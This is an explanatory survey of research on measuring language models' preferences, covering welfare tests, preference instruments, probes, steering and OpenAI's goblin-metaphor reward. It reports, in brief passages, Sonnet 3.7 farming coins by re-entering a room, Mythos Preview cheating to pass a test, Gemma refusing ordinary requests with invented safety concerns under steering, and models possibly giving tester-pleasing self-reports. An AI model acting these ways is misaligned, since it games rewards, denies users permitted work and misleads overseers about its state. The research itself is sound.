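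In April, Anthropic noticed that the link between preference and difficulty seemed to grow stronger as models became more capable. Later results make this look doubtful. Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 in general ability but has no clear preference for the hardest tasks, and Opus 4.8 prefers the easiest version of a task to the hardest. Yet one of Opus 4.8's favourite tasks was working out the properties of an unusual graph-colouring problem, so a list of a model's favourites can be misleading about whether it prefers hard tasks in general.

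The preference for inventive tasks has been more persistent. Anthropic measures a task's "generativity", or how much it calls for creating something new instead of retrieving information. For Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, preference rose with generativity across the whole scale. The newer method also found again that Mythos Preview preferred harder and more inventive tasks, which supports Anthropic's account of that model over Eleos's. It doesn't settle the disagreement, because Eleos tested unfinished versions.

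### How similar the models are

According to Anthropic, Opus 5 stood out for rating puzzle-like tasks much higher than earlier models did. Examples include a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself, and a history of physics in which Newton never published the *Principia*. This doesn't quite fit the description of Mythos Preview as preferring open-ended problems to well-defined ones. Perhaps a tight constraint appeals to these models when it makes the answer hard to find rather than obvious.

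Overall, though, Opus 5 ranked the 3,640 tasks in its test much as Mythos 5 did. The correlation between their rankings was 0.88, and between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 it was 0.78. These figures are about as high as the correlations Anthropic found between Mythos Preview's own answers when it asked that model the same question in different words.

Some of the agreement between models comes from harmful tasks. At least 80% of the fifty tasks that Opus 5 avoided most were also in the bottom tenth for each of the other models Anthropic tested. Comparing only harmless tasks would better show how similar the models' tastes are.

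Mythos 5.1 is similar to Mythos 5 in most respects, but Anthropic found that it cares more about tasks with high stakes. It also slightly prefers to decide for itself how to do a task, even when the final product would be the same. Invented languages are no longer one of its favourite themes, although it likes invention as much as before. This fits Anthropic's experiments on Mythos Preview, which suggested that the languages appealed mainly because they were new and complicated.

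It isn't clear where in training that underlying preference came from. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harm, which explains the aversion to harmful tasks, but it describes a preference such as generativity as further removed from what it trains on. Reinforcement learning on hard problems might teach a model to favour them, but that would not explain why Opus 4.8, which presumably had plenty of such training, prefers the easiest versions. Anthropic says it is unclear why models differ on its welfare tests, which include these.

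Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes them as the same underlying model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that their welfare assessment contained few surprises. This suggests that they choose tasks much as earlier models did, but it's weak evidence without the ratings.

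Mowshowitz was more critical in an earlier post, *Claude Opus 5*, complaining that Opus 5 seems better at giving the right answers to test questions and so inflates its results. The complaint applies most obviously to interviews about a model's own situation, but a model could also pick whichever task it expects the tester to approve of. The choice of the art installation counts slightly against that explanation, since a model seeking approval would more likely have chosen the water filter.

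## How far a measured preference depends on the question

Mythos Preview ranked tasks in much the same way under several wordings of Anthropic's question, but every wording asked it to pick one of two tasks. Preferences can also be measured in other ways, such as asking how much extra pay a worker would want for a dull job, or watching what the worker does with a free afternoon. When researchers try different methods on language models, they often get conflicting results.

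Earlier results had already suggested that measured preferences might depend on the question. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that models have coherent preferences, especially larger ones. Later that year, Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and topic they tested, and none at all in 54.2%. The two groups used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell which of these led to the different results.

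### Five ways of asking about the same outcomes

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only how preferences were measured. The 15 outcomes concern a model's welfare, not its style. They include shutdown, human oversight, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing conversation. Only two, engaging work and repetitive work, come close to testing whether a model prefers some kinds of task. The eight models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

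| Instrument | What the model does | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described situations | 2,400 |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points until the attached outcome, graded in numbers, puts it off | 3,000 |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the outcome graded in words | 2,400 |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth how much of another | 2,400 |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two situations it is about to choose | 1,200 |

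In a ramp, the prompt tells the model to collect as many points as possible, but one option also carries a penalty, such as a cut in the model's computing power. Hung varies the size of the penalty and records the level at which the model gives up the points. The numerical ramp covers 15 outcomes at five levels each, for a total of 75 questions. Eight models answer each question five times, which gives 3,000 answers. The five instruments together give 11,400.

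Forced choice and self-prediction gave almost identical rankings of the outcomes, with a correlation of 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. The negative correlation could be a mistake, because Hung had to write part of the verbal ramp's wording and may have reversed the scale. The numerical ramp doesn't have that problem, and the outcomes that models favoured in a forced choice still didn't predict where they would stop on it.

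Hung's five instruments therefore amount to about three. Anthropic's wordings for Mythos Preview all belong to the forced-choice family, so we should expect them to agree closely. We can't infer from them how the model would rank the same tasks on a ramp.

### What the 87.6% covers

Hung then split the variation in the scores into parts. Some of the difference between models' rankings stays the same whichever instrument Hung uses, with a variance of 0.0279. The rest changes with the instrument, with a variance of 0.1963. The share that depends on the instrument is

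$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963 + 0.0279} \approx 0.876$$

Hung also simulated 200 datasets in which the instrument made no difference. Their average share was 0.278 and the highest was 0.442, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.876.

The 87.6% attributed to the question is a share only of what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's, and the models have a lot in common. An order of outcomes shared by all the models and instruments accounts for 17.9% of the total variation, while stable differences between models account for 2.7%. "These models tend to prefer X" is therefore a safer claim than "this model likes X more than that one does". Anthropic's comparison of how much Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 like difficult tasks is the riskier kind of claim. Even the shared order isn't very secure, because another 29.7% of the variation comes from the instrument changing the order for all the models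 alike.

The figure also doesn't cover Claude. Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score, so Hung had to drop it from the main analysis, along with Llama and Hermes. Hung also planned a test in which the model makes its choice during a task, but did not build it in time. Every answer was therefore about a hypothetical situation, and the results compare ways of asking with each other but not with behaviour.

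Hung scored each outcome from 0 to 1 for how well the differences between models would hold up with new instruments. Human oversight scored 0.894, engaging work 0.624 and repetitive work 0.460. Four outcomes scored zero, including memory and leaving a distressing conversation. The score only measures differences between models, so an outcome that matters equally to all of them could also score zero.

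Two of the eight models, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3, share a base model and differ only in post-training. Their rankings correlated at 0.05, while Llama's correlated at about 0.6 with those of DeepSeek and GLM, which come from unrelated base models. This suggests that post-training determines the answers, but Hung could use only 37.1% of Hermes's answers, so the Hermes ranking may be mostly noise.

### More repeats or more instruments?

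Researchers often deal with unreliable answers by asking the same question more times. Hung's figures suggest that this helps very little. With *n* instruments and *r* repeats of each, the reliability of a model's distinctive ranking is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n} + \dfrac{0.3279}{nr}}$$

The last term is random variation between repeats. Ten instruments used once each give a reliability of 0.347, compared with 0.109 for one instrument used ten times. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each. That projection assumes new instruments would agree as poorly as the existing ones, so a better-designed set might need far fewer.

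### Letters, rooms and coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, did compare what models said with what they did. They began by asking three Claude models for their interests, sending each of three prompts 100 times. Another model then extracted keywords from the answers. These are the most frequent keywords for two of the prompts:

| Model | Invited to talk about anything | Asked what it would most like to talk about or work on, with complete freedom |
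|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | liminal (31), spaces (29), transitional (27) | understanding (84), consciousness (49), creativity (42) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | communication (53), AI (29), interaction (26) | consciousness (79), understanding (63), experience (42) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | evolution (55), communication (44), language (32) | creativity (44), language (40), AI (39) |

When Opus 4 could simply start talking, it wrote about in-between places and the natural world, including tidal pools and glowing sea creatures. "Consciousness" was not among its ten most frequent keywords, but it came second when the prompt asked what the model would *most* like to discuss. Tagliabue and Dung point out that the model often hinted at such ideas through metaphor, which a keyword count can miss. Even so, a researcher who used only the first prompt would have formed a different idea of Opus 4's taste than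 one who used only the second.

They then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room matched the model's stated interests, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The model saw previews of every letter before exploring. In some sessions it could move freely. In others, after four letters, it had to pay to enter rooms: 20 coins for the room that matched its interests and 2 for the room with criticism. In a third version, the model earned coins for entering rooms instead, 2 for the room that matched its interests and 20 for the room with criticism. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

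| Model | Letters from favourite room, free | With costs | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

An even split between the four rooms would be 25%. When they could move freely, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had said they liked, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. The first two models' choices matched their stated preferences better than Mythos Preview's did when Eleos tested it on harmless tasks. But they might have favoured that room because its letters were better conversation starters than a coding problem. Tagliabue and Dung could have checked this by filling one room with another model's favourite topics.

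The sessions with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that reading about a quarter of the letters in the favourite room still suggests a strong preference, because that room cost ten times as much as the cheapest one. But the models started with 200 coins, and a single payment of 20 let them read every letter in the room. Sonnet 4 failed to use this option and often got stuck in loops, so its fall from 55% to 28% is partly due to these failures. Nobody had told the models what the coins were for, so it isn't clear that spending them was a sacrifice.

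The rewards had a similar flaw, because the models earned coins for entering a room, whether or not they read anything. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the critical room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, or more than fifty entries at 20 coins each. This probably shows a habit of chasing any available score more than a change in what the model likes to read. Opus 4 sometimes did the same, but it called the pay scale "a cruel irony", and in one session it stopped visiting rooms altogether.

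Opus 4 also spent much of its time not reading any letters, and wrote in its diary of needing to "pause and integrate these experiences". A manager could reasonably object to this if the model were handling customer complaints, but its only instruction was that it was an AI agent reading letters, and it had no quota. Tagliabue and Dung did not grade its replies either, so the sessions don't show task distortion.

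### Changing the format of the answer

Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a wellbeing questionnaire written for people, with 42 statements and a total score between 42 and 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but this rose to 204 when the prompt told it to put its answer in a code block and to 195 when the prompt told it to dislike cats. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge whether an unrelated dialogue on a park bench was suitable for a newspaper.

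Scores were quite steady within each version. Opus 4's had a standard deviation of less than five points, and the block of code changed its score by more than five times that amount. Giving Opus 4 the standard version twenty times would have produced a precise score, but only for that formatting.

Format can affect choices between tasks too. A small test of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 used ten tasks from Anthropic's first test of Opus 4, along with "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models either replied in their own words or had to select an option in a fixed format. With "Do nothing" set at zero, each task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, but its size often varied a lot. When replying freely, the models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, which made those ratings much less certain.

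The agreement on signs is less impressive than it sounds. Five of the ten tasks were Opus 4's favourites and the other five were harmful tasks such as creating a pandemic virus, so almost any safety-trained model would put the two groups on opposite sides of "Do nothing". Ordinary tasks, such as a poem and a spreadsheet, would have been a harder test. Their scores would presumably be much closer together, so the format could also change which came first.

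### When a model can answer "it depends"

Another weakness of forced choices is that a model with no preference still has to pick something. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values mattered more in general, and revealed preferences by working out which values the models' decisions favoured in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so these preferences are "revealed" only in the weaker sense that Wang and colleagues objected to.

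In the comparison of the two rankings of values, a score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the models had to pick a side every time, the scores varied widely, and Llama 3.1 405B's was about 0.2. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, but not to the dilemmas, most scores improved, and Llama's rose to about 0.7. When they could give neutral answers to both, many of the scores fell to around zero or below.

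Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. Suppose a model consistently puts truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between creativity and adaptability. Forcing it to choose between the last two adds a random choice to its ranking, which a neutral option avoids. In the dilemmas, though, many models gave neutral answers so often that few decisions remained to build a ranking from.

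A match near zero is therefore weak evidence that models don't act on their stated values, since it may only reflect a lack of data. The 0.7 is also limited because it excludes the general questions to which Llama gave a neutral answer. Across the 24 models, between 48% and 100% of answers to the general questions were neutral. This may be the most useful result for measuring taste. If a model says "no preference" between plain and ornate prose nine times in ten when that answer is allowed, then picking the ornate version 70% of the time when it has to choose mostly shows how it breaks ties.

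Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring its decisions closer to the ranking, and Claude models' decisions moved further away. When there are 16 values to weigh, a list of priorities seems to be a poor guide to what a model will do, even when the list is in its instructions.

### Approved answers

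A more basic worry is that training may teach a model what to say about itself. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own circumstances at about 4.5 out of 7, higher than any earlier model. Part of the increase came from the model giving less weight to its own welfare, and Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether the model was less concerned or habitually denied its concern. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, thinks the model "learned to give approved answers on self-reports", though his theories about the cause are tentative.

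Mowshowitz quotes an analogy from Janus, an independent critic of Anthropic, in which a school surveys its pupils' mental health and wants the scores to improve every term. Unhappy pupils soon learn to smile and give the answers the school wants, even if nobody tells them to lie. Mowshowitz suspects that something similar happened to Claude indirectly, perhaps because accounts of earlier welfare tests got into its training data.

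Some of the evidence Mowshowitz collects is suggestive. One user had Opus 4.7 write eight continuations of a line about the retirement of old models, and all eight took a similar attitude. Eight from Opus 4.6 were completely different. Other users noticed that Opus 4.7 described its feelings in phrases close to Anthropic's own. The model also warned in 99% of interviews that its self-reports might not mean much because they came from training. Mowshowitz takes this warning seriously, but a model could also have learned that testers like to hear such caveats.

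Chris Olah of Anthropic replied that he knew of no training he would expect to damage honest self-reports. He added that he could be wrong and that the company's welfare team planned to investigate.

Consistency alone can't show whether a model has a stable view or has learned a script. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7's answers changed little between neutral and leading questions, and either could explain that result. Using several instruments reveals answers that depend on the wording, but it could miss an answer that training has made the same everywhere. In Hung's results, the most stable outcome was human oversight, a subject on which developers have strong views about what a model should say, though that may be a coincidence.

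Anthropic has since varied who asks the question in its tests. Mowshowitz describes in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* how the company asked Opus 4.8 which improvements to its situation it would choose, sometimes as Anthropic's welfare team and sometimes without mentioning Anthropic. When Anthropic was named, the model's top two choices were a say in its training and a say in the deployment of its successors. Without the name, these choices fell to ninth and twelfth. According to Anthropic, the model reasoned that its input might carry no weight if nobody at the company was asking. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may instead be telling the welfare team what it wants to hear.

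A test could separate these explanations by leaving out Anthropic's name but guaranteeing that the chosen improvement will happen. If a say in training ranked first again, Anthropic's explanation would be much more plausible.

Opus 4.8 also rated its situation slightly less positively than Opus 4.7 did, and Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic did not treat this as a failure. But he thinks the problem remains. In *Claude Opus 5*, he reports that Opus 5 called its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time and said 74% of the time that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic lists the integrity of these reports as the model's most frequent concern. These warnings are themselves self-reports, so we can't use them to judge how far to trust the others.

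Whether a preference came from training matters less for style than for welfare, because a trained preference for metaphors is still a preference. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a preference test than it does during assigned tasks. In the small test, Haiku 4.5 sometimes recognised the choices as a test and said so. Counting metaphors in reports that people requested for their ordinary work would avoid much of this problem.

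### What a sounder test would need

To find out whether a model prefers ornate prose to plain prose, a developer could offer it both kinds of writing task, count the metaphors it uses when a request leaves the style open, and check whether it still picks the ornate task when that task is longer. Hung's results suggest that the developer would learn more from these three different kinds of test than from three wordings of one forced choice.

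The order of the options also needs to vary. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models often gave different weights to identical investment portfolios when the labels or positions changed. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for asking models which traits they would rather have. The procedure compares each pair of traits in a fresh conversation, balances their order, and repeats the comparisons under different framings.

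The model should have a "no preference" option, and the developer should publish how often the model chooses it instead of dropping those answers. A separate round of forced choices could then detect weaker preferences. The choice should also determine what the model writes next. If an option carries a penalty, the penalty should change the work itself, for example by adding three more pages, because a penalty in coins that buy nothing is hard to interpret.

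Finally, the developer should check the result on new material. If the model prefers ornate reports about database outages, the developer can test whether it also prefers ornate recipes and letters to tenants. A preference can look strong in one setting and nearly vanish in another, as Opus 4.5's spiritual talk did when it talked to a second copy of itself. New material also makes it less likely that the model is giving an approved answer it learned for that exact test.

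## Signals inside the model that track what it favours

All the methods so far depend on what a model writes, which may change with the wording of a question or repeat an answer learned in training. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it reads a task. If some of these numbers track how often the model chooses that task, they could indicate a preference without anyone asking the model about it. Researchers still need the model's choices to identify those numbers, so this approach isn't fully independent of the earlier ones.

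### From choices to a probe

Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes in *Utility Engineering* (2025) to predict which outcomes a model would choose. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* applies the method to tasks, using Google's Gemma-3-27B.

The author collected 10,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gemma saw two at a time, named one and had to complete it. Each task took part in about 15 comparisons, mostly with tasks of similar appeal. The author then gave each task a utility, $\mu$, chosen to fit

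$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under a bell curve up to that point. A lead of 1 means an 84% chance, so a utility does the same job as an Elo score. Gemma strongly favoured mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. When the author repeated the measurement three times, the new utilities correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

Next, Gemma read each task alone, with no second task and no mention of a choice. The author recorded its activity halfway through its 62 layers (the successive steps of its computation), at the point where its reply was about to begin. This activity is a list of 5,376 numbers, *x*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

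$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

Fitting the probe means finding the weights *w* and constant *b* that bring the predictions $\hat{\mu}$ close to the measured utilities. With over 5,000 weights, a probe could match the utilities of the original tasks partly by luck. The author therefore ran a separate round of choices on 4,000 new tasks, using half to adjust the probe's settings and half for the final test.

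On the new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the utilities, and the probe predicted the winner in 77% of pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and the best possible score was about 87% because even the utilities don't fit Gemma's choices perfectly. The method also worked on GPT-OSS-120B, with a correlation of 0.915.

### Does the probe only recognise the kind of task?

A probe could predict Gemma's choices without measuring a preference. Gemma tends to choose mathematics, so a probe that only recognised mathematics would often be right. To check for this, the author trained probes on 11 of 12 topics and tested them on the one left out. The author ran the same test on activity from Gemma before post-training and from a small text-embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning.

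| Source of the numbers | Correlation on left-out topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma after post-training | 0.82 |
| Gemma before post-training | 0.63 |
| Small text-embedding model | 0.35 |

A reader commenting on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* objected that the embedding model was too small for a fair comparison. The author tried a much larger one, which did almost as well as Gemma before post-training. Much of that 0.63 could therefore come from a good description of the task.

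Post-training still added something, especially for harmful requests, security, mathematics and coding. But the author acknowledged that it might only have taught Gemma to gather information about the task at the point the probe reads. The reader suggested checking whether each model's activity predicts its own choices better than another model's activity does.

Leaving a topic out of the probe's training data is also a weak control for harmfulness. Harmful requests, security questions and attempts to manipulate the model were separate topics, so a probe trained without one of them could still learn from the others that harmful tasks have low utilities.

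A better control keeps the task the same and changes the preference. When the author told Gemma "You hate cheese", it chose tasks about cheese less often and the probe's scores for them fell. Across eight such subjects, the changes in choices and scores correlated at 0.95. The scores also tracked Gemma's choices when the preferences it was given conflicted, as when a character who loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious was offered a mathematics problem about cheese. A task's difficulty, harmfulness and topic stay the same whatever the character likes, so the probe can't be measuring only those.

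But the prompt adds new text, and anyone who read it could guess that a cheese-hater would avoid the cheese problem. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, using the larger embedding model. They had Gemma play a sadist called Damien Kross and compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. The probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones without the role, and 1.15 points higher with it. A probe that used only the embedding model's numbers scored the harmful tasks lower both times.

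This is good evidence that the signal in Gemma contains more than a description of the text. But the reversal appeared only after Gemma had processed the completed answer. The gap shrank without reversing when Gemma had processed only the request, and at both points in the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

The probe may also measure something broader than task preference. Gilg and colleagues found that it gave clearly different scores to true and false statements, even though they trained it only on task choices. A general signal for "good" or "right" could produce both results.

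### Do different characters share one signal?

Gilg and colleagues call the probe's list of weights a preference vector and tested whether it works for different *personas*, the characters a model can adopt. They compared Gemma's default assistant with six others, including a mathematician, a slacker and the sadist. The probe trained on the assistant predicted each persona's choices better than the assistant's own utilities did. For the sadist, the assistant's utilities correlated with the persona's at −0.15, while the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.24.

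A correlation of 0.24 is still low. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the probe would rank two tasks in the same order as the sadist only about 58% of the time. In May 2026, Gilg and colleagues described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but in their current abstract they claim only that some preference information transfers. The weaker wording fits better. When they trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe at 0.05 with the assistant's.

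### Changing the signal

Even if activity inside Gemma correlates strongly with its choices, it might not affect them, just as a barometer reading can predict rain without causing it. If researchers change the activity directly without changing the prompt and the choice changes, they have much better evidence that the activity influences the choice.

This kind of intervention is called steering. Gilg and colleagues replaced the activity *x* at each token of a task's description with

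$$x' = x + c\,N\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where *N* is the typical size of the activity and *c* sets the strength of the push. They pushed one task up and the other down by the same amount. As *c* went from −0.06 to 0.06, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to 99%. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. Averaged over the six other personas, the change was from about 5% to 95%, and steering could even make the sadist choose helpful tasks.

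The first Gemma experiment had found a change of only about 17%, using tasks that Gemma was already undecided about. The steering was probably applied too late in the computation, since the probe came from layer 31, and the follow-up found the largest effect at layer 23 and almost none after layer 35. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of *c* after looking at the results, but that choice alone can't explain a change as large as the one in the follow-up.

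The result may not hold for other models. The probe predicted choices even better in Qwen than in Gemma, yet steering changed Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points. That estimate is rough because the test used just ten pairs of tasks, but much stronger steering didn't increase the effect.

When Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activity, the model still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed more choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma's choices depend on many other directions, and that the random deletions disrupted some of them. So Gemma can choose without the preference vector, although a strong push along it can decide a choice.

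There is less evidence of this kind about style. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* includes a steering experiment on how a small model, Qwen3-4B, orders the words in phrases such as "men and women". Steering mainly changed how strongly the model favoured its usual order in each language, and did not impose the same order across languages.

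### Emotion signals in Claude

Anthropic looked for similar signals in Claude, using the Elo scores from its tournament of 3,600 tasks. It built a probe for each of many emotions from stories whose characters felt that emotion, and recorded the readings just before Claude replied to each task. These emotions had some of the strongest correlations with Elo score:

| Model | More active on favoured tasks | More active on disfavoured tasks |
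|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | surprised (0.42), exasperated (0.39) | indifferent (−0.61), resigned (−0.54) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ecstatic (0.62), alarmed (0.49) | compassionate (−0.57), skeptical (−0.53) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | surprised (0.44), enraged (0.44) | self-conscious (−0.61), docile (−0.52) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | awestruck (0.50), amazed (0.49) | indifferent (−0.61), resigned (−0.54) |

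Psychologists often describe emotions by *arousal*, how intense or activated they are, and *valence*, how pleasant they are. Arousal correlated with Elo score at 0.35 to 0.43 across the four models, while the correlation for valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concludes that the models represent more engagement on favoured tasks, but not necessarily more positive feeling. It suggests this is because many of those tasks involve hard problems or people in difficulty.

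Those people may affect the readings directly, because the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to pick the more helpful task, the emotion most strongly correlated with its choices was "desperate", at 0.48. That reading could easily reflect the desperation of someone in the text, such as the business owner who missed the loan deadline.

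The readings also depend on who is asking. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, the probes showed more joy and less fear in Claude Mythos 5 when a question began with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team.

Anthropic also measured how closely one feature (a recurring pattern of activity) in Mythos Preview tracks the model's choices. The feature represents intellectual tasks with several parts, and its correlation with Elo score was 0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation. This may only confirm that the model often picks tasks of that type. But the feature most resembles the emotion patterns for "stimulated" and "inspired", which hints that it represents more than the type of task. Anthropic doesn't report changing the feature to see whether the model's choices changed.

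### Does the signal mean that the model feels something?

Anthropic does not treat its probe readings as evidence for or against experience. Gilg and colleagues note that, according to some theories, an experience can feel good or bad only if there is an internal representation of things as good or bad. Those theories don't consider such a representation sufficient, so finding one in Gemma doesn't settle whether it has experiences that feel good or bad.

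*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) adapts a test from animal research, where scientists infer that a state is bad if an animal avoids the place where it occurred. Models wrote passages about two meaningless "zones", then reread them while the researchers steered the models' internal activity in a positive or negative direction for one zone only. With the steering off, the models chose which zone to continue in. Five of seven models robustly favoured a zone after positive steering and avoided it after negative steering, although the text was identical. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions.

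In OLMo, this link between steering and choice was nearly absent before post-training. It emerged mainly during training on preferred and rejected answers, although the model already had internal patterns for positive and negative states. Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo a tool that removed the steering. OLMo used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 7% under random steering. In one case, it wrote "I do not have personal experiences" while using the tool.

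Steering the passages changed the model's own choice about as much when they described visits by a woman called Maya. The models seem to have stored whether a zone was good or bad regardless of who had been there, much as a person can avoid a restaurant because of someone else's bad meal. This complicates the apparent explanation that the models were avoiding something unpleasant. Berg and Kaiser conclude that their results don't establish whether the models experience anything.

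### Does a low signal predict worse work?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model does worse work on tasks for which its preference signal is naturally low. Gilg and colleagues came closest by steering Gemma while it handled a single request, with no other task to choose. Under negative steering, it carried out 70% of harmless requests, down from 100%, and justified some refusals with invented safety concerns. In other tests, they steered only part of a long business request that contained no ethical problem. Gemma raised an ethical concern 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered an unrelated part of the text.

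Pushing the signal down can damage assigned work, since an invented warning about an ordinary email makes the email worse, but this doesn't show that the signal ever falls that low without steering. Under strong positive steering, Gemma sometimes turned down work as beneath it, so pushing the signal up didn't simply make the model more cooperative.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's representations of desperation grew stronger as it repeatedly failed a task, then dropped when it cheated to pass the test. This connects cheating with failure, which can happen on tasks the model likes.

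Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, graded models' work but did not measure the internal signal. They asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100, and the ratings correlated at 0.33 with the judged quality of the work. But the tasks with low ratings included counting to one billion, which no model could finish regardless of its motivation.

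Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, kept the task the same and varied the reward. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Each model had already ranked the possible outcomes, which included saving lives in a particular country. Blind judges preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging the models to do well gave a win rate of 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work. This is good evidence that a preferred reward doesn't improve the work, but a model could be unaffected by rewards and still do badly on a task it dislikes.

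A direct test could use the cheese problems. Researchers could steer Gemma's signal for the same arithmetic problem up or down, within its natural range, and count the wrong answers. They should also have judges grade the explanations, since a model could get the answer right and still explain it badly.

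## OpenAI's goblin metaphors and the reward that spread them

Probing a finished model can reveal a preference but not which part of training produced it. Researchers need the training records to find that out, and companies rarely discuss those publicly. OpenAI did so in April 2026, after goblin metaphors had appeared in its models' answers for months.

### A habit concentrated in one personality

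OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, just after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add them to the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can still be rare after its use nearly triples, and OpenAI writes that the increases did not look especially alarming.

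GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in creature words, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy". This option added a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

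Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. To compare a Nerdy response with any other, divide each group's share of the goblins by its share of the responses:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without that personality. Some of the gap could come from the prompt's request for playfulness, and some from the users, if people who choose "Nerdy" also ask more about fantasy games. But neither would easily explain why the mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

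### What the reward favoured

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Because the task was the same, a difference in scores couldn't come from some users asking about fantasy games. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

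A share of 76.2% would be unlikely to arise by chance if the reward had no leaning either way and the datasets were independent. The share requires at least 21 datasets, since 16 out of 21 is the smallest combination that rounds to it. Under those assumptions, the reward would favour the creatures in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same share would be even less likely.

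The audit doesn't show that the reward responded to the word "goblin" itself. Answers with goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have scored them highly for their jokes. OpenAI could test this by taking a high-scoring answer, replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little bug in your code", and scoring it again. If the score barely changed, the high score came from the rest of the answer.

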